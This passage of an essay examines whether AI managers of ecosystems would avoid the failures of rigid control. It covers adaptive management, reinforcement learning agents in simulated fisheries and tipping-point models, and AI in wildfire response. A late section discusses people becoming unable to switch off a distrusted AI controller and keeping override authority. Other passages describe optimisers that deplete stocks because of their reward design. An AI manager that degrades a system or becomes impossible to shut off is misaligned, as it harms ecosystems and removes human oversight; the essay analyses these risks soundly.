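Holling and Carl Walters, a fisheries ecologist, developed adaptive management in the 1970s for managers who know too little to apply such rules with confidence. Managers write down what they expect the ecosystem to do, usually as a model, and list rival explanations. They choose policies whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right, monitor what happens, revise the model and start again.

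An agency may not know whether salmon are scarce because of fishing or because silt has covered their spawning gravel. Under passive adaptive management, it acts on the likelier cause, for example by cutting the catch everywhere, and adjusts as results come in. If salmon recover, the reason could instead be better conditions at sea. Under active adaptive management, it cuts the catch in some rivers, cleans the gravel in others and leaves a few alone. Changes at sea should affect all the rivers, so the agency can learn more about its own policies by comparing them.

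Active adaptive management has rarely got beyond planning. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 attempts he had taken part in to plan it for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Many of the others had disappeared or were stuck endlessly refining their models. Ten years later he found that most of more than 100 attempts had never produced an experiment. He blamed the cost of monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

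Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, reached a similar result in a different way. They examined 187 papers from 2009 that mentioned adaptive management. More than half recommended it, usually in passing, but only 15 reported carrying it out. On average, those 15 described fewer than five of the eight steps in the original method, and they most often left out public participation and repeating the cycle. Nine reported success, but none compared the results with what another kind of management would have achieved.

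Lee, who had tried to use adaptive management as a policymaker, explained why managers resist it. They earn approval for pursuing a goal steadily, while an experiment may reveal that their policy does not work or whose interests it serves. Resource users may also see an experiment as a threat to their livelihood. Because of this resistance, some programmes labelled adaptive will be ordinary management. Lee recommended starting only after the opposing parties had agreed on the questions, and accepting evidence that made an answer more likely than not.

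This evidence doesn't settle whether control or management that allows variation works better. Managers have seldom tried the latter in full, so its poor record is mostly evidence about agencies and politics. But Holling and Meffe partly blamed agencies for the original problem, so a method that agencies almost never manage to carry out is a weak remedy.

### Test floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River just upstream of the Grand Canyon, is one of the few places where managers have repeatedly restored a disturbance and measured the results. The dam began holding back water in 1963. It traps most of the sand that used to enter the canyon, and it ended the large spring floods that piled sand into bars along the banks. Operators also introduced a new kind of variation by raising and lowering the flow each day to follow demand for electricity. The sandbars shrank, as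 did the campsites and sheltered backwaters they had formed.

In spring 1996 managers released about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for seven days, roughly half the size of a typical flood before the dam. Sandbars grew within days, but much of the new sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and a good deal of it washed away within months. Measurements showed that the river carried away most of the sand from tributaries within weeks or months, whereas planners had assumed it would collect on the riverbed for years and be available for a flood to lift.

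Managers therefore timed the next flood, in November 2004, to follow soon after a tributary had delivered fresh sand. Bars grew well in the upper part of the canyon, where the new sand lay, and much less further down. Managers released a third flood in March 2008, when there was more sand, and it enlarged bars more widely. Unexpectedly, young rainbow trout, an introduced species, survived unusually well afterwards, and their numbers rose sharply below the dam. Trout eat young humpback chub, a threatened native fish, and compete with them for food.

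Since 2012 managers have followed a standing plan that lets them release a flood once enough sand has arrived. They did so six times between 2012 and 2023. Surveys after the first three of these floods found that more than half of the monitored sandbars had grown each time, though ordinary flows then eroded many of them. Regular floods can evidently maintain larger sandbars than the canyon would otherwise have, but they cannot replace the sand trapped behind the dam.

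The work on fish was less conclusive. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed thousands of trout from a stretch of river where chub live, and chub numbers rose. But trout were also declining in a stretch that the crews had left alone, and drought had lowered the reservoir, which made the water below the dam warmer and better for chub. Without the untreated stretch for comparison, managers might have attributed the whole increase in chub to the removals, but even with it they could not separate the effect of fewer trout from that of warmer water.

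Glen Canyon is good evidence for adaptive management as a way to correct mistakes, since the 1996 flood disproved an assumption the dam's operators had relied on. It is weaker evidence for the golden rule. The floods are small and brief compared with those before the dam, and part of the water bypasses the turbines, so some electricity generation is lost with every release. Also, because there is only one Grand Canyon, nobody can compare the river with and without floods under the same weather.

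### Decentralised and private management

Cox warned that the pathology, though a criticism of central control, does not imply that agencies should hand ecosystems over to local communities or private owners. A general prescription to decentralise or privatise would be another panacea.

Private owners have a reason to protect what they will later sell, but it can be too weak to save a resource even when no agency suppresses its variation. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner may profit most by destroying a slow-growing stock. Suppose a whale population is worth 100 million dollars and can support a yearly catch worth 3 million. An owner who could kill every whale at little cost and invest the money at 6 per cent would earn 6 million a year instead.

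Local control has different limits. Texas ranchers inspected and treated their own herds for generations but could not drive out the screwworm, because flies kept arriving from untreated animals. Sterile flies protect every herd in a region whether or not its owner pays, so no single rancher has much reason to buy them, and governments had to cooperate across borders to maintain the barrier. Local people can still do things a distant agency cannot. Frias and colleagues recommend training community animal health workers, who see the animals often enough to find an infested wound early and report it while there are still enough sterile flies to contain the outbreak.

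## Whether a more capable AI manager would avoid the failure

Managers' shortcomings, rather than control itself, may have caused many of the failures so far. German foresters did not know that their spruce was exhausting the soil. Agencies cared about one product, officials planned only a few years ahead, and monitoring for screwworm declined. An AI manager, a system that chooses or carries out interventions in an ecosystem, might do better in each of these areas. It could keep a detailed model, plan for centuries, weigh many goals together and read every sensor every day. If poor models, short horizons, narrow goals and thin monitoring are the whole cause of the pathology, a capable enough AI should avoid it. Researchers have tested parts of this argument in simulation.

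### Learning to avoid a tipping point

Most of these tests use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent observes a simulated ecosystem, acts on it and receives a numerical reward. The agent isn't given the equations behind the simulation. Over thousands or millions of steps, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward.

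In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained an agent to manage an ecosystem that was drifting towards a threshold. A number represented an outside pressure such as temperature. It started at 0.19 and rose every year unless the agent spent effort lowering it. At about 0.215 the healthy state disappeared, and it returned only if the pressure fell to 0.165. The ecosystem also fluctuated at random, so it could leave the healthy state earlier by chance. The reward was the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of protecting it, which grew with the square of the effort. Ten units of effort in one year therefore cost ten times as much as one unit a year for ten years.

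The researchers compared the agent with a steady rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. The rule kept the ecosystem close to the threshold. In most of the 100 simulations, random fluctuations eventually pushed the ecosystem across, and the rule was too weak to bring it back. The agent made a large effort at the start to move the ecosystem a little further from the threshold. Its rewards were lower than the steady rule's at first but overtook them by about the 200th time step. The agent did nothing when the ecosystem was in very good condition, increased its effort steeply near the threshold, and usually rescued an ecosystem that had already tipped. In three of the 100 simulations, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent stopped intervening.

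Holling might have approved of this policy, which tolerates fluctuation while the system is safe and intervenes hard when it is not. The agent found it without being told to preserve variation, so a good optimiser does not necessarily try to hold everything constant. But the steady rule was a weak baseline, since a person who knew about the threshold could also have moved away from it.

The simulator also contained the threshold, and the agent could learn about it by crossing it repeatedly in training without causing damage. The managers of a real lake cannot do that, and Hillebrand and colleagues found that ordinary field data rarely reveal where a threshold lies. The experiment shows that an agent can learn how to act near a threshold that someone has already modelled, but not that it can find one.

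Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also trained an agent to set catch quotas for a simple simulated fish stock, and it did about as well as the best possible rule. They then gave it the record of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock declined markedly but the catch fell only slowly. The agent would have set much lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would then have recovered. The textbook rule also closes a fishery when the stock is low enough, so the managers may have lacked something other than better knowledge.

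### Several species at once

Real fisheries are more complicated, because species compete with and eat one another. In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a model with two competing species of fish and a predator that eats both. Boats caught the two prey species, and the growth rate of one of them fell by half over a century, as a crude stand-in for climate change. The researchers compared the agent with two standard rules. Under one, boats catch a fixed share of each stock every year. Under the other, they catch everything above a fixed stock size and nothing below it. The researchers tuned both rules on the same simulations, which made the comparison fairer than the earlier one.

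The agent scored higher than either rule, and far fewer of its 200-year runs ended early because a species had nearly died out. Much of its advantage came from reducing fishing for the prey when the predator became scarce, whereas the standard rules did not take the predator into account. With only one species fished, all the strategies did about equally well. This is good evidence for one part of the hopeful argument, since the agent did best where simple rules left out something important.

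The simulated manager had a perfect count of every species, and the boats obeyed its quotas exactly. When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues altered the model's parameters at random, the agents kept their advantage over the rule based on a fixed stock size. But the researchers trained a new agent for each altered model, so this does not show how an agent trained on one model would perform if the real fishery differed from it. They thought agents would probably have to train on many different models before anyone could use them successfully in fisheries.

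These agents were tiny by current standards. The one in the three-species fishery had two layers of 64 artificial neurons and trained in an hour or less on a local server. A much more capable AI could learn from richer simulations and help write them, so the weaknesses of these agents are a poor guide to what AI managers will eventually be able to do.

### What the manager aims for

A more capable manager is better at pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (2025), Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues optimised policies for three goals in the same simulated fishery. They modelled walleye in Alberta's lakes, where the number of young fish is occasionally 10 to 30 times its usual level. The simulated managers had only imperfect survey data, and the researchers tested each policy in 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

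When the goal was the largest total catch, very different policies did about equally well. The second goal rewarded steadiness, and two equal catches scored 32 per cent more than one double catch and a year with none. All the optimised policies then took roughly the same share of the stock every year. Under the third goal, only large, old fish counted. An agent that had data on both the size of the stock and the average weight of the fish scored about 30 per cent higher than any other policy. After a bumper year, it left the fish to grow for roughly a decade, then caught about three-quarters of the mature stock in a short burst.

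The training method was the same each time, and the goal determined how much the harvest varied. None of the three goals included resilience. The model's breeding equation also has no threshold at which the stock would collapse, so the simulations cannot show whether a steady harvest would make a collapse more likely.

A manager can pursue a reasonable-looking goal perfectly and still ruin the system. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, analysed a system that is either prosperous or degraded. In a prosperous system, low pressure is safe, while high pressure yields more but may cause a collapse. A degraded system yields nothing until it recovers, which it can do only under low pressure. The manager already knows all the probabilities, so a more capable AI could not improve on its knowledge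 of the system.

Suppose high pressure pays 1 a year and low pressure 0.5. Let δ, the yearly chance of collapse under high pressure, be 5 per cent and ρ, the yearly chance of recovery, be 2 per cent. These are close to the figures that Barfuss and colleagues assumed for fisheries. Let γ be the weight of next year's reward relative to this year's. For a system that starts out prosperous, the risky policy of applying high pressure until the collapse is worth a weighted average of

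(1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

a year. The cautious policy is always worth 0.5.

| Weight of next year's reward (γ) | Value of risky policy | Value of cautious policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Risky |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Risky |
| 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Cautious |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.50 | Cautious |
| 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Cautious |

The optimal policy changes at a discount rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a loss 20 years away counts for 36 per cent of its full value and one 50 years away for 8 per cent. The collapse typically comes after about 20 years and lasts about 50, so most of the damage is heavily discounted. The optimal manager therefore applies high pressure, and in the long run the system is degraded 71 per cent of the time.

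Barfuss and colleagues called a policy safe if it keeps the system prosperous in the long run, and sustainable if the expected rewards stay above an acceptable minimum in every condition the system keeps returning to. If that minimum is 0.3, the optimal policy at γ = 0.95 is neither. Over the full range of parameters, optimality, safety and sustainability led to the same choice only about 45 per cent of the time.

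Valuing the future as much as the present does not always solve the problem. If the chance of collapse were 1 per cent a year instead of 5, the risky policy would be worth 0.66 even without discounting. A manager who gave every generation equal weight would still choose it, even though the system would be degraded a third of the time.

Here the manager overuses the system, whereas the pathology comes from suppressing its variation. The failure is closer to that of Clark's whale owner, who profits most by killing every whale. It still gives reason to doubt that greater capability is enough, because a better optimiser would find the harmful policy more reliably.

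People choose an AI manager's planning horizon, even though it does not leave office after four years. An agent trained with a given γ favours strategies that bring rewards within about 1/ln(1/γ) steps, which is 20 years if γ is 0.95 and 100 years if it is 0.99. Discounting also makes training easier, so a γ chosen for technical convenience could end up determining how much the next generation's fish count. The three-species fishery had a similar bias in its penalty for a near-extinction, which was 100 divided by the year in which it happened. The penalty was therefore 10 units in year 10 but only half a unit in year 200. In a simpler, one-species fishery, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues found that the trained policy sometimes fished hard when the stock was almost gone. They thought this was left over from early training, when taking the last fish brought more reward than leaving them to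 an extinction that was coming anyway.

Designers can choose better goals. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained an agent to keep models of the world's climate and economy within set boundaries instead of maximising welfare. One model set a maximum for carbon in the atmosphere and a minimum for economic output. The agent found sustainable paths by timing a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. *BoreaRL* (2025) introduced a simulated northern forest where an agent changes the density and species of the trees once a year and must balance several goals. Both approaches move away from the single steady output of premise 1. But people still have to set the boundaries or weigh the goals, and neither approach protects a slow variable that nobody thought to include.

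### Wild processes as the goal

In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) raised the more radical possibility that a deep-learning system could keep ecological processes going at chosen sites without direct human intervention. Keeping places wild already takes a lot of work, such as reseeding and removing invasive species, and machines do some of it. The paradox behind the proposal, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Design, is that reducing human influence on nature requires more and more human interference. According to The Atlantic (2017), people would build this "wildness creator" and then leave it to develop its own strategies. It might block artificial light and noise, redirect water or send out drones to kill invasive species. Cantrell and colleagues did not claim that such a machine would ever be possible.

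Their proposal is closer to the golden rule than any of the simulated managers, because natural variation would be the aim instead of an obstacle. A machine that kept out artificial light and left fires and floods alone would mostly control people's effects on the site.

Defining "wild" would be difficult, however. A machine rewarded for making a site resemble its past would kill species that had moved there to escape a warming climate, the species Moore and Schindler want managers to accept. A site that stays wild only because drones patrol it may depend on control as much as a sprayed forest does. The owners could check by switching the machine off in part of the site and seeing whether the natural processes continued. They would also need to know why the machine acted as it did. Galaz and Mouazen (2017) made openness about the algorithms a condition of the idea in *“New Wilderness” Requires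 Algorithmic Transparency*.

### Disturbing a system in order to learn

Managers learn less about a system when they smooth its fluctuations, and a good enough optimiser should take this loss into account. Every action changes the system and also reveals something about how it responds. Control engineers call the problem of balancing these two effects dual control, a term the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced around 1960. A manager who plans far enough ahead will sometimes accept a worse result this year to gain information that improves results in later years.

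Suppose a fishery reliably yields 100 tonnes a year, and its managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that it could sustain 150. They can find out by catching 150 tonnes for one year. If the stock cannot sustain that, the trial and the recovery afterwards reduce the total catch by 60 tonnes. In the short term, the trial has an expected loss of 27 tonnes (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 60). But a successful trial would also add 500 tonnes over the following ten years, so the overall expected gain is 123 tonnes (0.3 × 500 − 27). Managers with a ten-year horizon would therefore run the experiment even if nobody had told them to value experiments.

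The same reasoning can rule out an experiment. If a mistaken trial pushed the stock past a threshold and closed the fishery for ten years, the expected loss would be at least 700 tonnes, against an expected gain of 165 tonnes. A good optimiser would not try to find that threshold, which is what most people would want.

Dual control therefore gives a manager a reason to keep some variation, though not necessarily the variation the ecosystem needs. Burning a few plots may be enough to learn how a pine forest responds to fire, but the rest of the forest still needs to burn. The manager also has less reason to keep variation as it learns, unless the ecosystem keeps changing.

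The agent that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested near a tipping point explored only during training, inside the simulator, and then applied a fixed policy. An agent trained on many different simulated lakes, and able to remember how the current lake had responded, might learn to test it with small changes. It would have to approximate dual control, because the exact method requires planning for everything the manager might come to believe, which can be computed only for small problems.

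In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of training with adaptive management. Their three American examples all used the passive form of adaptive management, which does not include designed experiments. On the Tallapoosa River, managers spent nearly a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower dam. Their model included only three river conditions and four flow patterns, and an AI could consider many more of each.

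Agents can also learn from historical records instead of a simulator. Smoothing limits what they can later learn this way, because records from a river that managers held steady contain few examples of other conditions. Chapman and colleagues identified judging policies that never appear in the records as a key challenge.

Better monitoring might reveal an approaching threshold without an experiment. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites research from 2021 to 2025 that used deep learning to predict tipping points, including those caused by conditions changing too fast. These methods could work better than the older warning signs, but a manager still has to decide how to respond to a warning. Chapman and colleagues mention one system that sorts approaching shifts into four types but does not recommend an action. Smoothing could also hide the evidence these methods need,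 as it can with the older warning signs.

### Advance warning of shocks

Greater intelligence alone would not let an AI manager escape Bode's law, under which damping fluctuations at some timescales amplifies them at others. In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) proved that, for linear systems, a version of the limit applies to any controller that gets no advance information about disturbances, however sophisticated it is. A manager with a perfect model of a lake still does not know when the next storm will come. Part of the proof also covers nonlinear systems, but it does not show at which timescales fluctuations will grow.

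Advance information loosens the limit. Martins and colleagues studied a controller that receives a preview of each disturbance through a channel carrying a limited number of bits per time step. In a system that is stable when left alone, C bits of preview per step can lower the average base-2 logarithm of the amplification factor from zero to as low as −C. One bit per year could therefore halve fluctuations on average, and a complete preview would let the controller cancel them entirely.

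The manager in the earlier example spreads each shock to a lake's inflow over two years, with an excess of 1 in the first year and 0.6 in the second. With a forecast, this manager could cancel the predicted part of each shock and smooth the rest as before. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, a forecast that explains three-quarters of their variance provides one bit of information about each shock.

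| Share of variance the forecast explains | Bits per year | Variance of 2-year cycles | Variance of 10-year cycles | Variance of extremely long cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 1.66 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

A value of 1 is the variance in a lake with no smoothing and no forecast. This manager's forecast must explain more than about 61 per cent of the variance to make the longest cycles weaker than they would be without management. With a poorer forecast, these cycles still grow, but by less than they would with no forecast.

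Some shocks give enough warning for this. A gauge upstream can show that a flood is coming, and surveys in Quebec can show that moths may soon reach New Brunswick. Other shocks give very little warning. Nobody can forecast a particular storm a year ahead, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues describe exceptional years for young fish as notoriously difficult to predict. A more capable AI may extract more information from the available data, but no more than the data contain. Systems that are unstable when left alone need some preview just to offset that instability. For the magnetic levitation device, whose errors grow by 22 per cent at each step, this takes the first 0.29 bits per step.

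Better foresight removes the danger that Carpenter and colleagues found in their models, because the manager can suppress slow fluctuations as well as fast ones. This may be what people want in a lake, but in Holling's African grassland, a manager who could foresee and prevent every burst of grazing would eliminate the deep-rooted grasses more thoroughly than the ranchers did.

### Shocks missing from the model

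A simulator contains only the kinds of shock its designers thought of. A model of Lake Michigan trout based on the catches from 1898 to 1940 would not have included the sea lamprey. Han, Varshney and colleagues argued in *A synergistic future for AI and ecology* (2023) that machine-learning models generalise too poorly to capture the effects of unexpected disturbances, partly because they often learn from data about a single system. The fishing agent of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Its quotas were furthest from optimal when the stock was very large, which had rarely happened in training.

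More capable AI should narrow this gap, since it can draw on knowledge of many ecosystems and consider a wider range of shocks. An AI that knew the lamprey was spreading through the Great Lakes might have added it to the trout model. But if the simulator still omits a shock, resilience to that shock earns no reward, while whatever provides it, such as a few unproductive grasses, takes up space that more productive plants could use. The better the agent is at optimising, the more likely it is to remove the grasses. Carlson and Doyle's simulated forest was fragile for a similar reason, because its firebreaks suited only the sparks its designers expected.

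Designers can train an agent on many different models, or make it keep a reserve that none of the models justifies. The size of the reserve depends on how much the designers think they have left out of the models, and they can't use a simulator to measure what is missing.

### Acting on the advice

Premise 4 concerns mill owners, ranchers and agency budgets, none of which were in the simulated fisheries. The Argentine fleet might have resisted a closure whether a person or an AI recommended it. Chapman and colleagues list shifting goals, staff turnover and political pressure among the risks to adaptive management, and an AI adviser would face all of them.

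An AI manager could still weaken premise 4. It might make monitoring so cheap that an agency would save little by cutting it, and it could keep comparing measurements of the soil or the fuel with its predictions long after the people who set it up had retired. But somebody would still have to pay for the response. An earlier warning of the screwworm surge in Panama would have shortened the wait for more sterile flies only if the programme had kept spare production capacity through the years when it seemed unnecessary.

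## Whether stronger control by AI would make the failure worse

If AI managers overcame these problems, they might hold ecosystems steady for much longer than agencies have. Holling and Meffe's argument gives a reason to worry about that, because the longer control works, the further a system can drift from any condition it could maintain without help. An unburned forest keeps gaining fuel, a sprayed forest keeps ageing, and a town behind a sound levee keeps growing. When control eventually fails, everything that has built up since the last failure is at risk, so better control could make failures rarer but larger.

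Whether rare, large failures do more total harm than frequent, small ones depends on how the damage from a failure grows with the time since the previous one.

### Three damage curves

In a hypothetical ecosystem, control has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year without AI and a 1 per cent chance with an AI manager, so the average time between failures rises from 10 years to 100. Each failure resets the system, as a fire does when it burns all the fuel. The damage from a failure depends on n, the number of years since the last one.

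The average yearly loss is the average damage per failure divided by the average number of years between failures. Let p be the yearly chance of failure and n the number of years since the last failure. The loss is 1 when damage equals n, and (2 − p)/p when damage equals n². If damage equals n for the first 20 years and then stays at 20, the loss is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| Damage from a failure | Average damage per failure (10% chance) | Average damage per failure (1% chance) | Average yearly loss (10% chance) | Average yearly loss (1% chance) |
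|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| n² | 190 | 19,900 | 19 | 199 |
| n, up to a maximum of 20 | 8.8 | 18.2 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

If damage grows in proportion to time, the AI manager replaces ten small disasters with one ten times as large, and the average loss stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, the average loss rises about tenfold. If damage levels off, the average loss falls by about four-fifths. People who agree on the AI's reliability can therefore disagree about whether to use it because they assume different damage curves.

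Experience would not settle the disagreement quickly, because a policy that is ten times worse in the long run could still give good results for a whole generation of managers. Even on the n² curve, the AI manager has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding failure for its first 20 years. Its expected total loss over those years is 26 units, compared with 115 under the weaker control, and its expected annual loss stays below that of the weaker control for about the first fifty years.

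Damage can also jump once enough time has passed since the last failure. In a dry pine forest, a fire in the first few decades may stay on the ground, while a later one kills the trees. Suppose that a failure within 30 years of the last one costs 1 unit and any later failure costs 100. The average yearly loss is then 0.52 units with a 10 per cent yearly chance of failure, 0.74 with a 1 per cent chance and 0.10 with a 0.1 per cent chance. A moderate improvement in control increases the loss, but a very large one greatly reduces it, because once a forest is old enough to burn down completely, further delay adds little to the damage. The worry therefore applies most to a manager that can prevent fires for long enough that the forest reaches the dangerous age, but can't prevent most of the fires after that.

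Real damage curves are hard to measure, but there is some reason to expect a steep curve at first for fire. A fire's intensity, the heat released along its front, depends on the weight of the fuel that burns multiplied by the speed at which the fire spreads. In the 1960s the Australian fire researcher Alan McArthur held that speed also rises in proportion to fuel, so doubling the fuel would quadruple the intensity. In later experiments in Western Australia, the height and arrangement of the fuel mattered more than its weight. Fallen leaves and twigs also stop accumulating once they decay as fast as they fall. The curve for a forest may therefore rise steeply for some years or decades and then flatten, although the number of houses at the forest's edge can keep growing.

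The illustration also assumes that the chance of failure stays constant. If old fuel makes fires harder to stop, even a very good manager will become more likely to fail over time, which is more reason to worry.

### Finding and attacking fires sooner

American fire agencies already use AI to find fires. An official of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service told Falconer (*AI's growing role in wildfire response*, 2026) that AI is part of many areas of wildfire management, including detection and monitoring. Most of these systems watch for fires and alert people, who decide what to do.

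Cameras are the most established of these tools. By late 2024, fire agencies in ten western states were using a system from Pano AI that combines tower-mounted cameras with satellite images and other data. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024), the cameras helped crews and equipment reach one 2023 fire in Washington state 20 to 30 minutes earlier than they otherwise could have. This is a useful gain, but it comes from a single fire and doesn't show how much land the cameras kept from burning.

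Satellites in high orbit watch a region continuously but cannot see small fires, while those in low orbit can see small fires but pass over only three or four times a day. *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* (Callaway, 2026) describes a plan by the non-profit Earth Fire Alliance to solve this with more than 50 satellites in low orbit. The first three fully functional ones went up in July 2026, and the rest should follow within four years. Google Research is studying ways to use satellites and AI to check the whole world for car-sized fires every 20 minutes, according to *Ask a Scientist* (Lanquist, 2026).

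Putting fires out automatically is much less advanced. TechSpot described using drones to fight wildfires directly as an unexplored tactic, although several American fire departments were looking into it. The most demanding public test so far was the XPRIZE Wildfire contest, which held its autonomous firefighting finals in Alaska in June 2026. Mouallem explains in *How to win an XPRIZE* that each system had 10 minutes to find and extinguish a test fire within 1,000 square kilometres, without attacking a decoy such as a barbecue or campfire.

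Five teams had qualified, but after several withdrawals and a late replacement only three competed. One was the defence company Anduril, which looked for fires with a sensor tower and aircraft, and used drones to drop balls of fire retardant. It failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Another team, Dryad, used sensors among the trees to detect gases from smouldering material before flames appeared. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* had offered a grand prize of $3.5 million, but nobody won it. The organisers still awarded $4.55 million across the whole competition, including $2.2 million to Anduril.

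Baydemir (2026) reviewed this technology in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression* and similarly concluded that good components do not add up to a system that is ready for use. This could change within a few years, so the Alaskan results are better evidence of what the technology can do in 2026 than of the limits of the approach.

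### Would faster attack deepen suppression?

The doubts Falconer reported about AI in the 2026 season concerned its accuracy and the shortage of data on extreme fires. The warning about fuel comes from research on suppression in general. Kreider and colleagues found in simulations that stronger suppression, including faster arrival by crews, increased the suppression bias. Their study did not test AI, but earlier detection would also get crews to fires sooner.

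However, AI might not share crews' tendency to stop more of the fires that burn in mild weather than of those in hot wind. Suppose 100 fires a year escape crews in some region, 40 in mild weather and 60 in hot wind. If new tools stop half of the mild-weather fires but only a tenth of those in hot wind, 20 and 54 are left, and the share in hot wind rises from 60 to 73 per cent. If the tools stop half of both kinds, the share stays at 60 per cent and the number of fires in hot wind falls to 30.

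Very early detection could bring the second result closer, because even a fire that wind will soon drive through the treetops starts small. XPRIZE notes in its account of the finals that a drone can put out a fire only in its earliest stage, which is why Dryad tries to detect smouldering. But strong wind can ground small aircraft, and it leaves less time before a fire grows too large for them. To find out which effect is stronger, agencies would have to record the weather at each ignition and how quickly they detected the fire.

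Even if AI stopped mild and severe fires equally well, the land they would have burned would keep its fuel. This matters most where suppression has been weak. In ASCE (2025), Maxwell Brodie, who heads the firefighting technology company Rain, recommended stationing autonomous aircraft in remote places with plenty of fuel and few people, such as Canada's boreal forests. Crews have often been unable to reach fires there quickly, and many of those forests naturally burn at high severity. The aircraft could protect isolated towns, but using them everywhere would extend suppression to forests where remoteness had partly limited it.

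The same technology can also help people use fire. Federal agencies use drones to light burns as well as to map fires and find hot spots (Hossain, 2026, *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*). The Forest Service has a large drone that drops small ignition spheres to burn out places crews cannot easily reach, according to the aviation magazine Vertical. On California's Dixie Fire, drones dropped such spheres on a mountainside one night, ahead of the flames. The new fire moved slowly downhill, consuming fuel, until firefighters could safely put it out near a town, according to Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*.

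This was an emergency measure rather than a routine burn to restore the forest, but the same equipment can be used for both. Cameras and satellites could also make it safer to leave a mild fire alone, since managers would know sooner if it started to spread dangerously. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues are developing a model that predicts how several fires will behave under different levels of suppression and recommends where to send crews. Its forecast for a low level of suppression could help a manager decide whether to let a fire burn.

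Some companies want to reduce the fuel. Oman Observer's *Tech startups innovate to snuff out wildfires* describes dozens of start-ups founded in response to worsening fires, including Kodama, which uses laser scanning to map overgrown forests. WNYC's *How AI is helping fight wildfires* covers robots that clear vegetation. Clearing can reduce fuel, but it does not do everything fire does, such as opening the cones of some pines.

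The XPRIZE contest's stated aim is to end destructive wildfires so that people and "beneficial wildfires" can safely coexist (XPRIZE, 2026). But its finals tested how quickly a machine could put out a fire, not whether it could recognise one worth leaving to burn. Managers of American national forests now try to suppress nearly every unplanned fire, so better detection there will mostly lead to faster suppression. If policy allowed managed fire, the same detection cameras could lead to more burning in mild weather.

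### Dependence on the controller

An AI manager can also make a failure worse if people lose the ability to do without it. By 1930 the United States had more than 8,000 fire lookouts, mostly towers. Callaway reports that only a few hundred still have staff, although no technology can yet provide complete coverage on its own. If cameras and satellites keep improving, agencies may see little reason to pay for the lookouts that are still staffed.

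Suppose an AI system spots 99 fires in 100 while they are small and lookouts spot 90, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they miss one fire in 1,000. If the agency dismisses the lookouts because the AI is better, it misses one in 100, ten times as many. On a day when the AI is not working, it misses all of them. Comparing the AI's record with the lookouts' would not reveal these extra misses.

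A power cut, a cyberattack, a faulty update or an unpaid bill could stop an AI controller. A large fire could also destroy the communication links the system depends on, so the system would be most likely to fail when people needed it most. Because one system may cover a whole region, many places could lose protection on the same day, before crews were in position.

People might also want to switch the controller off deliberately, because they find a fault in it or no longer agree with its goals. This becomes harder as the ecosystem comes to depend on the controller. In the budworm model, stopping the spray in a mature forest releases an outbreak. An agency in that position might keep a controller it distrusted because switching it off would cause the disaster the controller was meant to prevent. This lock-in is also a safety problem, since being able to switch off a faulty machine is an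 important protection against its mistakes.

Baydemir recommends that human operators keep the authority to approve and override what firefighting robots do. Fire officials still have that authority in 2026, according to Falconer. The authority will remain useful only if they have enough crews, skill and time to take over. An agency could check this by regularly running part of the system without AI. It could also limit how much fuel may build up under its protection and keep some defences that need no controller, such as firebreaks and patches of recently burned land.

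An AI manager could take similar precautions itself, but its designers would have to include shutdowns in its training. If its goal also counted losses after a shutdown, it would have an incentive to keep the forest in a condition that people could manage without it. Like the agents trained near a tipping point, it might accept lower returns for a wider margin of safety.

### One mistake in many places

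Agencies in different countries have long copied one another, as the spread of German forestry shows, but they have usually adapted what they copied to local conditions and made some different mistakes. If hundreds of agencies used the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake in the same year, which would be a fast version of Cox's panacea path.

If 100 forests each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the failures are independent, one forest fails in an average year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all the forests instead share a flaw that causes failure once a century, the average is still one forest a year, but all 100 fail at once. No undamaged forests are then left for seeds and animals to spread from, and no neighbours have crews to spare. Callaway notes that firefighters and equipment are already stretched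 as fire seasons in different countries begin to overlap.

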